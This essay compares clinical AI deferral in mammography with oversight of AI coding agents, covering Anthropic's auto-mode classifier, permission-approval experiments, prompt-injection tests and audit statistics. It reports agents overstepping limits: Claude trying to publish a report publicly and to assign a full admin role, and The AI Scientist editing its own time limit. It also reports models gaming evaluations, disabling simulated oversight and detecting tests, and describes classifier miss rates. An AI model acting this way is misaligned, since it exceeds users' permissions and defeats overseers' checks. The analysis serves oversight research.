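Regulators could measure whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on how effective the oversight is. A checklist could confirm that a radiologist is present, has had training and can override the model. An experiment could insert old mammograms with known cancers that the model had scored as low risk into a radiologist's ordinary list, and count how many the radiologist finds. The share found would indicate how much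 detection the programme would lose by leaving such mammograms unread. If it were close to zero, the programme would be paying for a review that catches almost none of the cancers the model misses.

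## What the clinical record says about human oversight of advanced AI

An AI agent turns a goal into a plan and carries it out with software tools, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. One proposal for overseeing capable agents is to have them act alone when confident and ask a person otherwise, which is the same rule as deferral in screening. The clinical studies show what deferral depended on in clinics, but none of them tested an agent, so any conclusion drawn from them about agents is an analogy unless data on agents support it.

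Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published data on how often users approve an agent's actions, interrupt it or are asked for a decision. Claude Code used to ask users to approve individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, in new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August, a classifier would check each action instead. The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems, and the agent then usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, users have to approve actions again. Anthropic published its data to support this change, so it had an interest in the results.

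### A fixed question for each case

A mammography model is used to decide the same thing about every woman, whether to recall her. Researchers can therefore compare the model's accuracy with the clinicians' at each score the model gives and find where the clinicians do better. Automation also seems easier when the question is narrow, as it is for retinal photographs compared with chest X-rays.

This feature may carry over to agents, since Anthropic's classifier answers much the same question about each action, however varied the work. A developer can test its answers on known examples and adjust it, as a hospital adjusts a threshold.

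But users delegate more than single actions. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argues that they also delegate discretion, the judgement about how to reach a goal. Every step can then look harmless while the result is wrong. The paper cites The AI Scientist, a research agent that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Editing code is routine for such an agent, so a check on single actions could easily miss this. Screening is therefore a better analogy for approving a single action than for judging whether an agent did a whole task properly.

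### Outcomes that become known

Developers need confirmed outcomes to fit a deferral rule, and services need them to check the rule later. Breast screening eventually provides most of these outcomes, but a service that discharges patients on DERM's result may never learn of a cancer that DERM missed.

Coding agents are easier to check than AI systems used in screening. A failed test can reveal an error within minutes, rather than at the next screen three years later, and logs can record each step the agent took.

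Other errors become visible only on closer review. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, agents sometimes appeared to have completed a task but had relied on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. A user who looked only at the result would count it as a success, just as an answer is counted as correct when DERM and a dermatologist make the same mistake.

### How many cases it takes to show that harm is rare

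Even with known outcomes, it takes many cases to show that harm is rare. Suppose an auditor follows up n cases and finds no misses. If the true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If an auditor checks 1,000 cases and finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no misses, or about 47,000 with one miss. AITIC's AI workflow excluded 19,917 mammography examinations from human reading, which would have been too few to show such a low rate even if double reading had found no cancers among them.

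Suppose a company's agents take a million unreviewed actions a month. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, that is 100 a month. To show that the rate is lower, staff would have to follow up about 30,000 randomly chosen actions and find no harm. At two minutes each, this would take 1,000 hours. If staff recognised only half of the harmful actions they saw, they would have to check about 60,000.

A random sample also reveals little about the most dangerous actions. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. A random sample of 30,000 actions would include about 240 of these. Finding no harm among those 240 shows only that the rate of harm among irreversible actions is below about 1 in 80. The company could sample irreversible actions alone, but it would need to identify them reliably.

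The bound is also too optimistic when cases resemble each other. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, in which content such as a web page contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. It ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. If all 720 attacks were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 240. If the ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the test would have only 72 independent cases, and the rate could be as high as about 1 in 24.

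### A stable stream of cases

In mammography, a threshold could stop working after a scanner upgrade. Agent developers can respond as hospitals did, by tracking how often the classifier blocks actions and recalibrating it when that rate changes. Some agents also do fairly uniform work. Adobe, for example, uses Claude Code in auto mode to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished changes.

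General-purpose agents do less stable work, because users keep giving them new kinds of tasks. The longest Claude Code sessions grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to Anthropic's autonomy study. In a separate usage report, Anthropic found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub had more than doubled since late 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems can perform worse in new contexts, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails.

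Frequent updates make the 3/n problem worse. If a developer replaces the model after an audit of 30,000 actions, the audit's result is only indirect evidence about the new version.

Unlike models that read mammograms, agents also face attackers who write text to mislead them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the auto mode classifier by planting synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it caught about half of the new attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

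### A person who can judge the case

Deferring to a person helps only if that person is more reliable than the model on some cases, and radiologists were rarely more reliable than the two most accurate tuberculosis models.

Users of an agent have information that it may lack, such as what they want and which files matter. They also seem willing to object to an agent's general approach. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Some of those rejections may reflect preferences about the work rather than safety concerns.

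Cosmic, a software company, reports in its summary of Anthropic's autonomy study that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

The 97% approval rate for individual actions does not prove that users were careless, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The published totals imply the following results:

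| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89%. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing.

They also became less careful over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The prevalence effect may be part of the reason, since dangerous commands were rare.

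The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not protecting their own projects, so real users might be more careful. The experiment also tested a system that constantly asks for approval. Under the deferral proposal, an agent would ask less often, and a larger share of its requests would involve real danger. People might judge those requests better, but the experiment did not test this.

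Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. But users could choose their mode, much as PRAIM's radiologists chose when to use AI, so the two groups may have had different tasks. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

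### A model with no stake in whether it defers

A mammography model gains nothing by closing a case. It produces a score, and people or a separate rule decide what happens next. Developers can keep this separation for AI agents by giving another system the power to stop an agent.

In an incident inside Anthropic, disclosed in August 2026, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site without asking the user. A separate classifier blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked that too. Both incidents are evidence for using a separate check rather than relying on an agent to recognise when it should ask.

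On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while users interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic. The 16.4% figure measures how often the agent asked, but not whether it asked in the right cases. A mammography system that deferred 16% of examinations at random would be no help in choosing which ones a clinician should read.

An agent's training may also discourage it from asking. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, it can lose part of the reward by stopping to ask. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly find loopholes in evaluations. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" sometimes disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. The situations were artificial, and Bengio and colleagues say current systems lack the capabilities needed for people to lose control of them.

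The leading models can also often detect when they are being tested. If a model asks for permission more often in tests than in real work, even 30,000 test cases without a miss would not show how it behaves in use. Mammography models do not have this problem. A random audit of real work, like the one in Texas exam scoring, would be better evidence, provided the agent could not tell which actions the auditors would check.

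### Ben Green's critique and the replies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it can then make matters worse by giving officials false confidence in a faulty algorithm and shifting the blame for its errors to junior staff.

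Experiments on automation bias in radiology and Anthropic's experiment with permission requests support part of this argument. But Green is mainly concerned with people who review an algorithm's decision as it is made. In the CoDoC simulations, clinicians judged the deferred cases themselves, with no model decision to approve, and evidence that people are poor at checking a model's decisions does not show that they are poor at making their own.

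Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, write that the evidence is mixed and that oversight can work under four conditions. The overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, have control over their own actions, and intend to reduce the risk. Anthropic's testers could block a command, but many may not have understood the danger or stayed attentive.

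Sterz and colleagues also describe a promising form of deferral in which the model proposes a set of possible answers for each case. The set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability. If it has only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, limiting the person to these answers made the combined decisions more accurate. The guarantee holds on average over many cases, so any particular answer may still be wrong.

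Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and then get approval through a public, democratic process. NICE's evidence requirements for DERM are partly similar, but NHS services can use DERM while the company collects that evidence.

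Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that institutions should plan for human error. He distinguishes people who can influence a decision before it takes effect from those who audit and correct it afterwards, because the two groups need different safeguards. He also criticises draft Article 14 of the EU's AI Act for requiring effective oversight while giving little guidance on how to achieve it.

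Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted to use an AI agent would need evidence that the people approving its actions could recognise dangerous ones, and could not rely on an approval button alone. Anthropic's experiment would count as evidence against their ability to do so.
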